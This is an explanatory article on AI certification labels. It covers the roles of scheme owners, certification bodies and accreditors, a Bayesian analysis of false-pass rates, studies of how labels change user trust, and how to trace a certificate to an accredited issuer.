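# AI certification labels: what must be known about the auditors, the criteria and their weighting

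## What an AI certification label claims and when it is credible

An AI certification label is a public mark that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, may carry once it has met the criteria of a certification scheme. Similar, older marks include Energy Star on household appliances and the CE mark on goods sold in the European Union. People look for such marks when they cannot inspect a product themselves. For example, an employer who buys software to rank job applications does not see its training data, and a rejected candidate sees even less.

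*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of hidden property. Outsiders can detect "credence attributes" only through many observations. For example, one decision will not show whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike, though ten thousand may. "Potemkin attributes", such as how thoroughly the developer tested the tool before release, stay hidden however long an outsider watches. Certification can help with both, because a certifier can collect more data than any single buyer and can ask for records that the developer shows to nobody else.

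Organisations are still launching new AI certification labels. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported in October that the British Standards Institution (BSI) had launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management. Three weeks later, AIQA Global, which describes itself as the first independent AI governance ratings firm, announced a "Certified Product Seal" in a press release, *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026). Buyers will find it harder to learn how good the checking behind such labels is. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) called the quality of AI assurance services on the British market "currently unclear". To judge a label, a buyer needs to know who awards it, where its criteria came from, how the scheme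 weighs them and what ties the auditor has to the applicant. Users have raised the same questions in interviews.

### From application to label

Fennick, an invented company, sells a tool that ranks job candidates by their CVs. Its customers want to know whether the tool discriminates, and they have some reason to ask. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Freiberger and Buchmann, 2024) uses a CV filter that prefers men as its example of how a language system can deny people opportunities, and New York City already requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Fennick decides to seek a label, which makes it the applicant.

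The label belongs to a scheme owner, in this case a charitable foundation, which sets the criteria and rules and controls the right to use the mark. A criterion is a condition that an auditor can check, together with the evidence needed to decide whether it is met. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), written partly by people who work for an AI audit firm, requires that a criterion let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion. "The tool is fair" fails that requirement, so a criterion has to be more specific, such as "On last year's applications, the tool shortlisted women at no less than four fifths of the rate for men." The foundation also needs a pass rule, which turns the findings on single criteria into a decision to award or refuse the label, and it may weight some criteria more heavily than others.

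Fennick applies to a certification body, the organisation that decides on certification and issues the certificate. They first agree on the scope, which might be version 3 of the tool when used to rank applicants for office jobs in Britain. That scope would exclude version 4 and warehouse jobs. An auditor then gathers evidence and judges whether the tool meets each criterion, either by testing it directly or by examining tests that Fennick ran. According to Lam and colleagues, direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping, but an auditor who reviews the certification applicant's own tests completes large audits faster and avoids judging their own work.

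ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the two standards organisations' vocabulary for this field, lists three steps between an audit and a certificate. These are a review of the audit results, a decision, and "attestation", the issue of a statement that the object fulfils the requirements. Fennick may put the label on its website only after all three. During the surveillance that follows, the certification body repeats some of the checks and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the tool no longer meets the criteria.

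An accreditation body, in turn, examines under its own rules whether the certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in a stated task, and formally recognises it if so. The accreditation body does not certify Fennick's tool.

The same chain exists for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO does not issue certificates itself, but certification bodies such as BSI do. According to BSI's own page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, it was the first certification body accredited for this standard by UKAS, the British national accreditation service. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Management Systems*, from the certification company DEKRA, describes the process for its clients: an on-site audit, a report, a certificate and seal valid for up to three years, two surveillance audits, and then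 recertification.

A certification body can employ the auditor and also own the scheme. Cihon and colleagues described a Danish label for IT security and data use, then still under development, for which one organisation, funded by certification fees, would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out limited audits. They saw a moral hazard in this arrangement.

### Who does the checking

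Fennick could instead have tested its own tool and published the result. The ISO/IEC vocabulary calls that a first-party assessment, and the resulting statement a declaration. If a large employer tests the tool before buying it, that is a second-party assessment, because the employer has a user's interest in the outcome. The vocabulary also classes consumer organisations and regulators who apply consumer protection law as second parties. A third party neither supplies the tool nor has a user's interest in it. Only a third party's attestation counts as certification, and ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) accordingly treats certification to ISO/IEC 42001 as third-party work.

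An audit by an outside firm can still be a first-party assessment. If Fennick hires a consultant to run an internal audit under Fennick's control, the assessment is first-party even if the report is issued in the consultant's name.

Everyday usage is looser than the ISO/IEC vocabulary. Cihon and colleagues, for example, use "self-certification" for what is a "declaration" in that vocabulary. They rate it low for accuracy because the applicant has a conflict of interest. They argue that heavy penalties after the fact could partly compensate for this, though hardly for a system whose first failure would be a catastrophe. They rate third-party certification of AI systems higher, as "high" in their summary table but "medium" in the accompanying text. These ratings are judgements from a review of seven programmes and proposals, so they support little more than a ranking.

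### What the label is attached to

A label gives a yes-or-no result. The audits Lam and colleagues describe end in a pass or a fail so that the people relying on them can act on the outcome, whereas a risk assessment may end in an open-ended list of concerns. A graded rating falls between the two. LEED, the rating system for green buildings, has four levels and gives partial credit, so a building can reach a level without doing well on everything. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue for certifying AI with similar tiers. A system strong on safety and transparency could then earn an entry-level certificate before there was long-term evidence of its effects.

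A graded label gives more information than a plain one, at least to readers who know the scale. With a plain label, Fennick may have barely passed and still display the same mark as a rival that easily met every criterion. A buyer who does not know how many tiers a graded label has may mistake the lowest tier for full approval.

The difference between a certified product and a certified management process matters more. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* states that certification under that standard applies to the management system. The certified "organisation" may be a single department of a larger firm, or even a new business that is not yet fully operational, if that business can show suitable policies, procedures and governance. Fennick could therefore hold the certificate before its tool had ranked any candidates. An employer who sees DEKRA's seal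 next to a picture of the product on a supplier's website could easily think the product itself was certified.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten AI governance instruments and concluded that a system could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's assessment for high-risk AI and the main American risk framework, and still bring no measurable benefit to its users. They also found that only one of the ten, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, gave buyers a strong market signal, while ISO/IEC 42001 gave none.

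Process certificates still have some value. How a developer works is a Potemkin attribute, which only someone with inside access can verify. Cihon and colleagues, who wrote before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, regretted that no AI programme certified processes. They pointed to research on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which found that certified firms more often had the required practices in place and that firms with those practices had better environmental results. These findings are correlations from another field.

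Product certificates have their own weakness in that they can go out of date. If Fennick retrains its ranking model a month after the audit, the certificate no longer describes the current tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "live certification," under which a certificate would remain valid only while its underlying assumptions hold, and a material change would automatically downgrade it or flag it for review.

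### Belief and good reason for belief

A survey can show whether people believe a label, but whether they have good reason to believe it depends on the scheme. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) offers a way to separate the two by defining a person's trust in an AI model as warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by imagining a change in the model's ability to do what it should and asking whether the person's trust would change too.

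The same test applies to labels. Suppose Fennick's next update made the tool favour men. Employers' trust in the tool is warranted if the certification body would then withdraw the label and employers would trust the tool less as a result. If the label would stay on the website anyway, their trust is unwarranted, even while the tool happens to be fair.

Much of the evidence on certification labels concerns only whether people trust them, not whether the labelled systems deserve that trust. The three studies in *Beyond Black Boxes* found that a simple certification label raised people's trust in AI and their intention to use it. However, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect. People can also trust a label that has no real scheme behind it. Amtivo, a certification company with an interest in the subject, ran a British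 survey that mixed three invented trust marks with ten real ones. By its account, one person in three fell for the fakes, one of which was "UKPAS", for a plumbing scheme that does not exist.

Real certification schemes can drift towards what Cihon and colleagues call symbol-substance decoupling. The symbol is the statement that an object meets the criteria, and the substance is whether it does. The two are decoupled whenever a scheme awards the label to an applicant that does not comply or refuses it to one that does. To prevent this, the management research that Cihon and colleagues review recommends ongoing assessment by qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's paperwork.

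TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites, told the public that it recertified every holder of its seal each year. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the charges, and the final order, issued the following March, forbids it to misrepresent its certification process (FTC, 2015). Without the yearly check, a site could keep the seal after its privacy practices had worsened, so the seal was no longer evidence of a site's current practices, even though many of the sites may have had good practices throughout.

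A scheme can also fail when applicants really do meet its criteria. If the foundation's only criterion were a written fairness policy, Fennick could write one, earn the label honestly and keep ranking men above equally qualified women. Cihon and colleagues use the term means-ends decoupling for cases where meeting the criteria does not achieve the scheme's purpose.

### The chance that a labelled system meets the criteria

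How far a label should raise a buyer's confidence depends on three quantities. Let b be the share of applicants that comply with the criteria, s the chance that a compliant applicant passes, and f the false-pass rate, which is the chance that a non-compliant applicant passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a labelled system meets the criteria is

b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

The top line is the share of all applicants that comply and pass. The bottom line adds the share that pass without complying.

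Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants comply with the criteria (all the inputs here are invented). An auditor who passes 90% of compliant applicants (s = 0.9) gives 540 of them the label. With a false-pass rate of 0.05, the auditor also passes 20 of the other 400. Of the 560 labelled systems, 540, or 96%, meet the criteria. The table repeats the calculation for weaker auditing and for a lower share of compliant applicants.

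| Share that complies (b) | False-pass rate (f) | Compliant systems with the label | Non-compliant systems with the label | Chance that a labelled system complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 540 | 20 | 96% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 540 | 120 | 82% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 540 | 320 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 270 | 210 | 56% |

At a false-pass rate of 0.8, the label is close to useless. A buyer who picked an applicant at random would have a 60% chance of getting a compliant system, and certification adds only three percentage points. With a false-pass rate of 0.3, the label is right 82% of the time when 60% of applicants comply, but only 56% of the time when 30% do, even though the auditor's pass rates are the same in both cases. The label always multiplies the starting odds of compliance by s/f, which is 3 for this auditor, and those starting odds depend on b, the share of applicants that comply.

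If untrustworthy sites are as likely as trustworthy ones to hold a label, the label carries no information, and if they are more likely to hold it, the label is a bad sign. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derived this condition and tested it on about half a million popular websites, using automated safety checks by the firm SiteAdvisor. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 94.6% proved trustworthy, against 97.5% of the sites without one. Edelman's counts imply that about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined its applicants more closely, and 284 of its 287 sites were trustworthy, though the advantage over uncertified sites was not statistically significant.

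The TRUSTe result has two caveats. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also marked sites down for sending large volumes of email and for bundling adware, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, so some of the "untrustworthy" sites may have met all of TRUSTe's criteria. A stricter auditor would not have caught any such sites, because the fault lay in the criteria.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version appeared. It replied that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. The refusal rate is weak evidence either way. The auditor in the third row of the table refuses 140 of 1,000 applicants, or 14%, and its label is still nearly worthless, while an excellent auditor with mostly good applicants could also refuse 12%. The required changes are a better argument, if they were substantial,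 because an applicant that fixes its faults before certification joins the compliant group.

Lax auditing can also lower b over time. A label that is easy to earn is most valuable to applicants that could not earn a stricter one, which is the adverse selection in Edelman's title. In TRUSTe's historical membership lists, the share of untrustworthy sites rose from 0% of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. To calculate these shares, Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did at the time of the study.

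Facts about the auditor bear on both s, the chance that a compliant system gets the label, and f, the chance that a non-compliant one does. An auditor who cannot see Fennick's test records, or who fears losing Fennick's fee, will miss faults, which raises f. A merely clumsy auditor lowers s and raises f. An over-strict auditor mainly lowers s, which buyers of labelled systems will barely notice. If 60% of applicants comply (b = 0.6) and f = 0.05, cutting s from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the chance that a labelled system complies only from 96% to 95%. The strictness mainly hurts applicants. The share of refused systems that comply rises from 14% to 39%, so a missing label becomes much weaker evidence against a product.

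Criteria and weights determine what "meets the criteria" means. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a post, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women hold the necessary qualification. Fennick's tool shortlists those 80 people. It meets a criterion that requires qualified candidates to have the same chance whatever their sex, but it fails the four-fifths criterion because the women's rate of 30% is only three fifths of the men's 50%. Freiberger and Buchmann note that the literature contains many definitions of fairness, some of them contradictory. Two schemes with flawless auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on this tool, and the formula would give each label a perfect score. Weights can have a similar effect. If the pass rule lets Fennick offset a failed bias criterion with points for good documentation, the tool counts as compliant, and a rejected candidate who sees the label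 learns nothing definite about bias.

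## What users ask about a label and what changes their trust

Ordinary users who see a label ask about its auditor, its criteria and how the criteria are weighted. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) ran the first study to ask users about AI certification labels, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. They interviewed 12 people at length and then surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Both groups saw the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation had developed for digital services in general. Its 35 criteria cover four areas: security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction".

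### The questions people ask

The interviewees, who included a bicycle messenger, a waitress, a dancer, a retired teacher and five students, had heard of AI but did not work with it. Before trusting the label, they wanted to know how the criteria had come about, how the auditors weighted them and who was responsible for awarding it. They also wanted auditors with no financial ties to the organisations they certify and no other direct dependence on them. One interviewee hoped for an NGO "without any vested interest".

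The evidence that interviewees asked about weights is weaker than the evidence for their other questions. One interviewee quoted in the paper asked who had created the label, who monitored it and who awarded it, but none of the quotations mentions weights. The question about weights appears only in the researchers' summary, and their discussion later rewords it as a question about how the criteria informed the audit. The interviewees may have asked something vaguer, such as what the auditors did with the criteria.

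They also read the label's headings in different ways. Eleven of the 12 found that the definition of security covered what they had in mind. Nine said the same about data protection and eight about reliability, but only two did about "fair user interaction", under which the scheme requires equal treatment of users and forbids price discrimination based on their data. Twelve people are too few to show how common the confusion is. Even if the sample had been random, two out of 12 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 2% to 48%. Still, the gap between security and fairness is too wide to attribute to chance. The survey respondents rated "fair user interaction" 81 out of 100 for importance, above reliability at 77, so people may value the heading without knowing what the auditors check under it.

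Interviewees said the label lacked information on how well the AI performs. One wanted a criterion showing whether a system had been right 99% of the time or only 80%, and some feared that a label without accuracy figures would lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, 21% disagreed and the rest did neither. One interviewee worried that AI labels would multiply as they have on organic food, where shoppers can hardly tell about 20 labels apart. Another called the four headings beautiful words, "but all blah blah blah", and admitted to skipping such texts.

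People may more typically skip checking a label. In Amtivo's *Britain’s £5 Billion Trust Problem*, the survey that included invented trust marks, 72% of 1,560 British adults had never checked a mark or would not have known how. Amtivo did not ask about AI labels in particular, but people who raise good questions in an hour-long interview may well not pursue them when choosing a product.

Experts and lay users ask for different things. *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI of a study with the same name, describes interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. The lay users took certification as a clear sign that they could trust a system, whereas the experts' trust depended on how robust the certification process was. To stop fraudulent labels, the experts wanted technical safeguards such as cryptographic identification, and the lay users wanted strict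 laws and penalties. Both groups wanted checks to continue after certification, but the experts would tie them to updates and the lay users preferred an annual review. If Fennick retrained its recruitment tool every month, an annual review would examine only one of the year's twelve versions.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), another interview study, found that interviewees usually did not specify whether their reasons for trust concerned labels or AI systems in general. Some of their doubts had little to do with labels, including 20 remarks expressing general scepticism about AI and eight about regulation. A better label would not satisfy someone who objects to automated hiring itself.

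### How far a label raises trust

In their survey, Scharowski and colleagues asked each respondent to choose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendation, route planning or price comparison). Respondents rated how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label and rated the same two systems again, assuming both had earned it. The last column of the table, newly calculated from the published averages, gives each rise as a share of the gap between the first average rating and 100.

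| Rating | Without label | With label | Rise | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 18% |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 | 20% |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 | 18% |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 | 16% |

All four rises were statistically significant and, by the usual conventions, small to medium. Reactions varied widely. The standard deviation of the change in high-stakes trust was 17.9 points, about twice the average change.

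Scharowski and colleagues concluded that labels have more effect when the stakes are high. In their study, 63% of respondents preferred to see a label in the high-stakes case, compared with 22% in the low-stakes case. The effect on trust is less clear, because the paper reports a test of the rise in trust ratings in each case but no test of the difference between the two rises. Low-stakes ratings also started closer to the top of the scale, so they had less room to rise. As a share of the room available, ratings rose about equally in both cases.

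A bigger problem is that the same people gave both sets of ratings. Between the two, they were asked whether they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label, and 71% said yes. Someone who has just said yes has a reason to give a higher rating the second time, if only to be consistent. No comparison group rated the systems twice without hearing of a label, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the survey procedure rather than the label.

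The Swiss Digital Initiative, the foundation that owns the label, contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the study's representative sample. The researchers disclosed the payment and stated that the foundation had no other involvement. The sum is small, and the weaknesses in the study's design matter more, but a reader who applied the interviewees' own standard would want to know about it.

*Beyond Black Boxes* avoids the problem of repeated ratings by comparing separate groups. In the first of its three experiments, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. About half also saw an invented certification label with a short explanation. Participants rated the system's competence (cognitive trust) and its goodwill and integrity (affective trust) on scales from 1 to 7. Those who saw the label rated the system 0.95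 points higher on cognitive trust and 0.84 points higher on affective trust.

The second experiment, with 232 people, added a longer label that listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by the European Commission's expert group. Compared with no label, the plain label raised the competence rating by 2.06 points and the longer one by 2.63. The plain label's effect on competence was roughly double that in the first experiment, although the label, scenario and recruitment method were the same. The label raised trust in both experiments, but the results give little indication of how much a real one would raise it.

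Listing the requirements partly meets the Swiss interviewees' request for information about the criteria. But a list of principles does not include the pass mark or the evidence the auditor saw. In the third experiment, the text accompanying the longer label mentioned a specialised foundation and a panel of experts who had verified "certain criteria". It gave no thresholds or weights, but people still trusted the system more.

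The weighting seems to matter even less to people once they are looking at a product. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people from Germany and Austria a series of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some carried a traffic-light label, with red, yellow or green for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Participants read a description of the same seven European requirements but were not told how these combined into one colour. Pfeuffer left this out on purpose because, in her view, objective rules for assigning such levels do not yet exist. Even so, trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose steadily from red to green, and participants put a higher price on products with a better colour.

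In an analysis she describes as exploratory, Pfeuffer also found that participants who rated their own knowledge of AI as high trusted green products more and red products less than other participants did. The colours had less effect on those who rated their knowledge lower, although designers often recommend labels for people who know little about AI.

### Who awards the label

Scharowski and colleagues asked survey respondents an open question about who should be responsible for awarding such a label. They classed 48.7% of the answers as government, 37.4% as an NGO and 5.3% as a company. The remaining 8.6% included ethics committees and consumer protection bodies. Lay users in the 30-person interview study held similar views, and according to OwnYourAI only one of them supported private companies. Some interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* wanted a central body, and one proposed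 that users themselves certify AI, "quite democratically".

These answers fit poorly with the existing market, in which companies such as DEKRA issue certificates for AI management systems. They are also hard to apply, because a question about who should "award" a label does not distinguish between the scheme owner, the certification body and the auditor. A respondent who answered "government" might or might not accept a private auditor working to public rules.

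What people say they prefer may not be what changes their trust, and experiments are better evidence of what does. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports two conjoint experiments with 203 German participants. Participants judged AI certifications that differed in several features at once, and the researchers used these judgements to work out how much each feature contributed. The choice of certifying organisation had the most influence on how trustworthy a certification seemed. The criteria and the frequency of certification had a moderate influence, while a code of conduct and self-certification had hardly any.

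That ranking depends partly on the options in the packages. If the organisations ranged from a respected public agency to an unknown firm while the sets of criteria all looked sensible, the organisation would be bound to count for more. The ranking is therefore better evidence that the certifier's identity matters a good deal than that it always matters more than the criteria.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study in which seals in general did not change participants' trust in an AI system. Trust rose only when participants trusted the institution that issued the seal. This finding calls for a little caution, because people who readily trust institutions may also readily trust AI. Still, it fits the conjoint result and would explain why a seal with an unfamiliar name on it might have no effect on trust.

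Participants in the same study most wanted a seal to verify the AI system, but verification seals were the kind they understood least. The Swiss interviewees had a similar difficulty with fairness. Because people in both studies could not easily interpret the assurance they wanted, they had to rely on whoever gave it.

In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch (2024) also studied which kinds of certifier consumers prefer. They offer their results as a guide for businesses choosing a certifier, and policymakers can use them when deciding who should certify AI. But if Fennick chose its certification body because job applicants liked its name, Fennick would gain their trust whether or not the body's auditors were competent.

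People also care about what the certificate covers. For high-risk uses, Kahdan and colleagues found that participants trusted a certificate for the AI application itself more than one for the development process or the management system. For low-risk uses, certificates for the management system worked best. Most people would count hiring as high-risk, so Fennick's customers would probably trust a certificate for the tool more than one under ISO/IEC 42001, if they noticed the difference.

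### What people make of a missing label

Someone who sees no label on a product cannot tell whether the product failed the audit or never had one. Scharowski and colleagues count this among the main limits of voluntary labels. In Pfeuffer's experiment, participants rated unlabelled fridges and voice assistants about the same as those with a yellow light.

This creates a problem for voluntary labels with several levels. A maker who expects a red light does better by not applying, because buyers will then treat the product as middling. If enough makers of poor products stay away, most of the labels issued will be yellow or green, and the worst products will be sold with no warning. A compulsory scheme would prevent makers from opting out.

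In the third experiment of *Beyond Black Boxes*, people rated an unlabelled system as less competent, and were less willing to use it, when another system carried a label. The 846 participants, recruited to resemble the British population, rated two fictional systems. One group saw a label on one of the systems, and the other group saw no labels. The group that saw a label rated the unlabelled system's competence at 3.92 out of 7, against 4.21 in the other group. Ratings of its goodwill did not differ significantly.

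The difference in what participants read helps reconcile the two findings. Pfeuffer's unlabelled products came with no comment. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, an introduction explained that certification labels exist for AI systems that meet established criteria, and every unlabelled system came with a statement that it "has not received a certification label". Shops do not post such notices, so customers will often not notice that a label is missing, and the loss of trust in unlabelled products is then likely to be smaller.

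The notice also affects the main comparison in that experiment. The labelled system scored 5.06 for competence and the equivalent unlabelled one 4.27, but the people who gave the lower score had just read that the system lacked a certificate. Some of the 0.79 gap may come from the notice lowering trust rather than the label raising it. The researchers sensibly chose this wording so that everyone would be equally aware that labels existed, but the result applies best to a market where buyers already expect a label.

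### When people have used the system

Participants in most of these studies never use an AI system. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, the consultancy's summary of another study, describes an online experiment in which 644 people used one to identify bacterial infestations. Some people had a certified system and others an uncertified one, and the systems also differed in reliability.

Before using the systems, participants trusted the certified ones more, with an average of 3.53 against 3.19, and were slightly less vigilant about them. After use, certification no longer had a direct effect on trust, and the system's reliability influenced trust most. Certification could even lower trust indirectly, because a certified system that performed badly fell further short of what people had expected.

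The study also found that, among people with an unreliable system, those who believed it was certified were better at following its advice when the advice was correct. This result is harder to explain. One possible reason is that users of a poor system tend to dismiss all its advice, and a certificate makes them slower to do so. If so, the certificate could also make them slower to abandon a system they should stop using.

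Experience can correct misplaced trust only if users find out about mistakes. Someone who uses an AI system to spot bacteria may soon learn that it has missed some. A candidate rejected by Fennick's tool never learns whether a fair tool would have decided otherwise, and even the employer sees only the people it hired. Because bias in hiring is a credence attribute, belief in an unsound label could last for years.

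### Why the results conflict

The table lists the effects on trust. The scales differ, so numbers from different rows cannot be compared directly.

| Study | What people saw | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | An existing Swiss label, rated by the same people before and after | Up 9.1 points of 100 at high stakes, 6.6 at low stakes |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | Seals for AI systems | No general effect, but a rise among people who trusted the issuer |
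| *Beyond Black Boxes* | An invented label on fictional systems, with separate groups | Competence rating up by 0.8 to 2.6 points on a 7-point scale |
| Pfeuffer | Red, yellow and green labels, all seen by the same people | Higher with each level, with unlabelled products close to yellow |
| OwnYourAI | Certified and uncertified systems that people then used | 3.53 against 3.19 before use, no direct effect afterwards |

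Another study tested an AI seal on a system that recommends breakfasts and found no effect. OwnYourAI's summary suggests several reasons: the seal was new and had no established institution behind it, little depended on the recommendation, and seals explain little about how a system works.

Low stakes are the least convincing of these reasons as a general explanation. Music recommendations are about as low-stakes as breakfast, yet the label in *Beyond Black Boxes* raised trust as much for music as for hiring. Participants noticed the difference in stakes, rating the hiring system as much more consequential for them. The third experiment also had enough participants to detect a small effect. Stakes probably influence how much people want a label, and which kind, more than how much it raises their trust.

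An unfamiliar issuer is a better explanation, but it cannot be the whole explanation either. Participants in *Beyond Black Boxes* could not have known the issuer, because the researchers had made up the label. They were given a description, which in the third experiment said that a foundation specialised in assessing AI had awarded the label after experts checked the system. A few reassuring sentences like these may make up for an issuer's lack of reputation, at least among people who have no reason to doubt what an experiment tells them. On a real website, visitors see the label but seldom read the paragraph explaining it.

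Much of the remaining conflict probably comes from how the experiments drew attention to the label. Pfeuffer's participants saw red, yellow and green lights in turn, which encouraged them to compare. The Swiss respondents rated the same system twice, and only the label changed. Both designs made it obvious that the researchers were interested in the label. People can more easily overlook a label that appears once, among prices and pictures.

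Researchers have studied seals on websites for much longer, and their results conflict too. In *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024) argue that a certification's effect depends on the circumstances, which would explain why earlier studies disagreed. With AI, one such circumstance may be how much people trust the system before they see a label. Scharowski and colleagues report that willingness to use the AI rose with a label from 36 to 64 in the hiring scenario, but only from 75 to 80 for price comparison. People were warier of the hiring system at the start, so the label had more doubt to remove. No single experiment has yet varied the issuer, the wording and people's starting trust together, so this explanation of the conflicting results remains a conjecture.

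### Why a rise in trust does not show that a label is sound

In several of these experiments, a labelled system could not have been better than an unlabelled one. Pfeuffer assigned her colours to the products at random, so the fridges with a green light were no more trustworthy than those with a red one, and the whole difference in trust came from the label. This is good practice because it isolates the label's effect on people, but it also means that a careful scheme and a worthless one would have produced the same result.

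A trust rating is not a probability, but if we treat the average Swiss respondent's 49.4 as a 49.4% chance that the high-stakes system met the criteria, we can roughly estimate how much a label from each of those two schemes should have raised trust. If an auditor passes 90% of compliant applicants and 5% of non-compliant ones, the label should have raised the figure to about 95%. If that auditor passes 80% of non-compliant applicants instead of 5%, the figure should have risen only to about 52%. The actual rise, to 58.5, would be right if the auditor passed 62% of non-compliant applicants. The respondents knew nothing about any auditor's false-pass rate, so they could have matched their trust to the scheme only by luck.

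Users would be right to trust a product less if it carried certain labels, such as the TRUSTe seal in Edelman's data. An experiment might still have found that the seal raised their trust.

The owner of a weak scheme could learn from these studies how to make it look strong, by listing well-known principles on the label, describing the experts behind it and adding a respected name. This could raise trust without reducing the number of false passes. To find out whether users can tell the difference, researchers would have to show them labels from schemes with different false-pass rates, along with the information each scheme publishes, and see whether they trust the stricter schemes more.

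## Identifying who awards the label and who checks them

When Fennick puts the foundation's label on its website, a cautious employer should ask for the certificate behind it, because the label may show only a logo and a name. A usable certificate shows the issuing body's full legal name, a certificate number, the scheme or standard, the scope, and the issue and expiry dates. An outsider can use these details to trace the label to its issuer and find out whether anyone checks that issuer's work.

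### From the logo to the register

The employer should first look up the issuer's legal name in a company or charity register. Several companies can share a brand, but accreditation belongs to a particular company and may not cover certificates from a sister company with the same logo. In September 2025 UKAS listed seven certification bodies that were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, under names such as "BSI Assurance UK Ltd" and "TUV UK Limited".

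The applicant's own website is a poor source for this information. TRUSTe, the privacy seal company, changed from a non-profit to a for-profit corporation in 2008. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe then failed to make its clients update their privacy policies, which still described it as a non-profit in wording TRUSTe had supplied. A visitor who relied on such a policy would have wrongly believed that a non-profit had awarded the seal. If the employer cannot find a legal entity behind Fennick's label, the remaining checks are impossible, and the label deserves no more trust than Fennick's advertising.

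The organisation named on the label may not be the one that issued the certificate. In Fennick's case, the foundation owns the scheme, a separate certification body made the decision, and the auditor may work for that body or for a subcontractor. The foundation should publish a list of the certification bodies it authorises. If the body on Fennick's certificate is not on the list, it may have had no right to award the label. Where a scheme publishes nothing about these roles, it is safest to assume that one organisation fills all of them and that nobody reviews anybody else's work. A missing auditor's name matters less, because the certification body is responsible for the auditor's findings, but without the name outsiders cannot check the auditor's ties to Fennick.

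Accreditation bodies publish directories of the certification bodies they have accredited. Each certification body has a schedule listing the standards and activities its accreditation covers. The employer should read this schedule instead of trusting an accreditation logo on the certificate, check that the legal name and standard on the certificate match the directory, and confirm that the accreditation is current. The employer should also check any unfamiliar accreditation body, since anyone can set up an organisation and call it an accreditation body. Many national accreditation bodies belong to an international recognition agreement, under which members assess one another.

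A competent certification body may lack accreditation because none exists yet in a new field. Burges Salmon, a British law firm, noted in its account of the UK government's 2025 roadmap that existing certifications for AI assurance had no UKAS accreditation. An employer shown such a certificate has to look for other evidence of competence, such as the auditors' qualifications and published methods. Claiming accreditation that the directory does not confirm is far more serious than having none, because the claim is probably false.

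Fennick's certificate could also be forged, expired or withdrawn, so the employer should confirm it with the issuer, ideally in a public register. The entry should match the certificate's number, holder, product version and dates. The two main international standards for certification bodies do not require them to publish a complete register, but do require them to tell anyone who asks whether a given certificate is valid. If there is no register, the employer can therefore ask the issuer directly, and should disregard the certificate if the issuer will not confirm it.

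### What accreditation tests

ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services, so it would apply to the certification of Fennick's ranking tool. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that certify management systems. Both require a certification body to use competent people, manage threats to its impartiality, handle complaints, and leave the certification decision to someone who did not carry out the audit.

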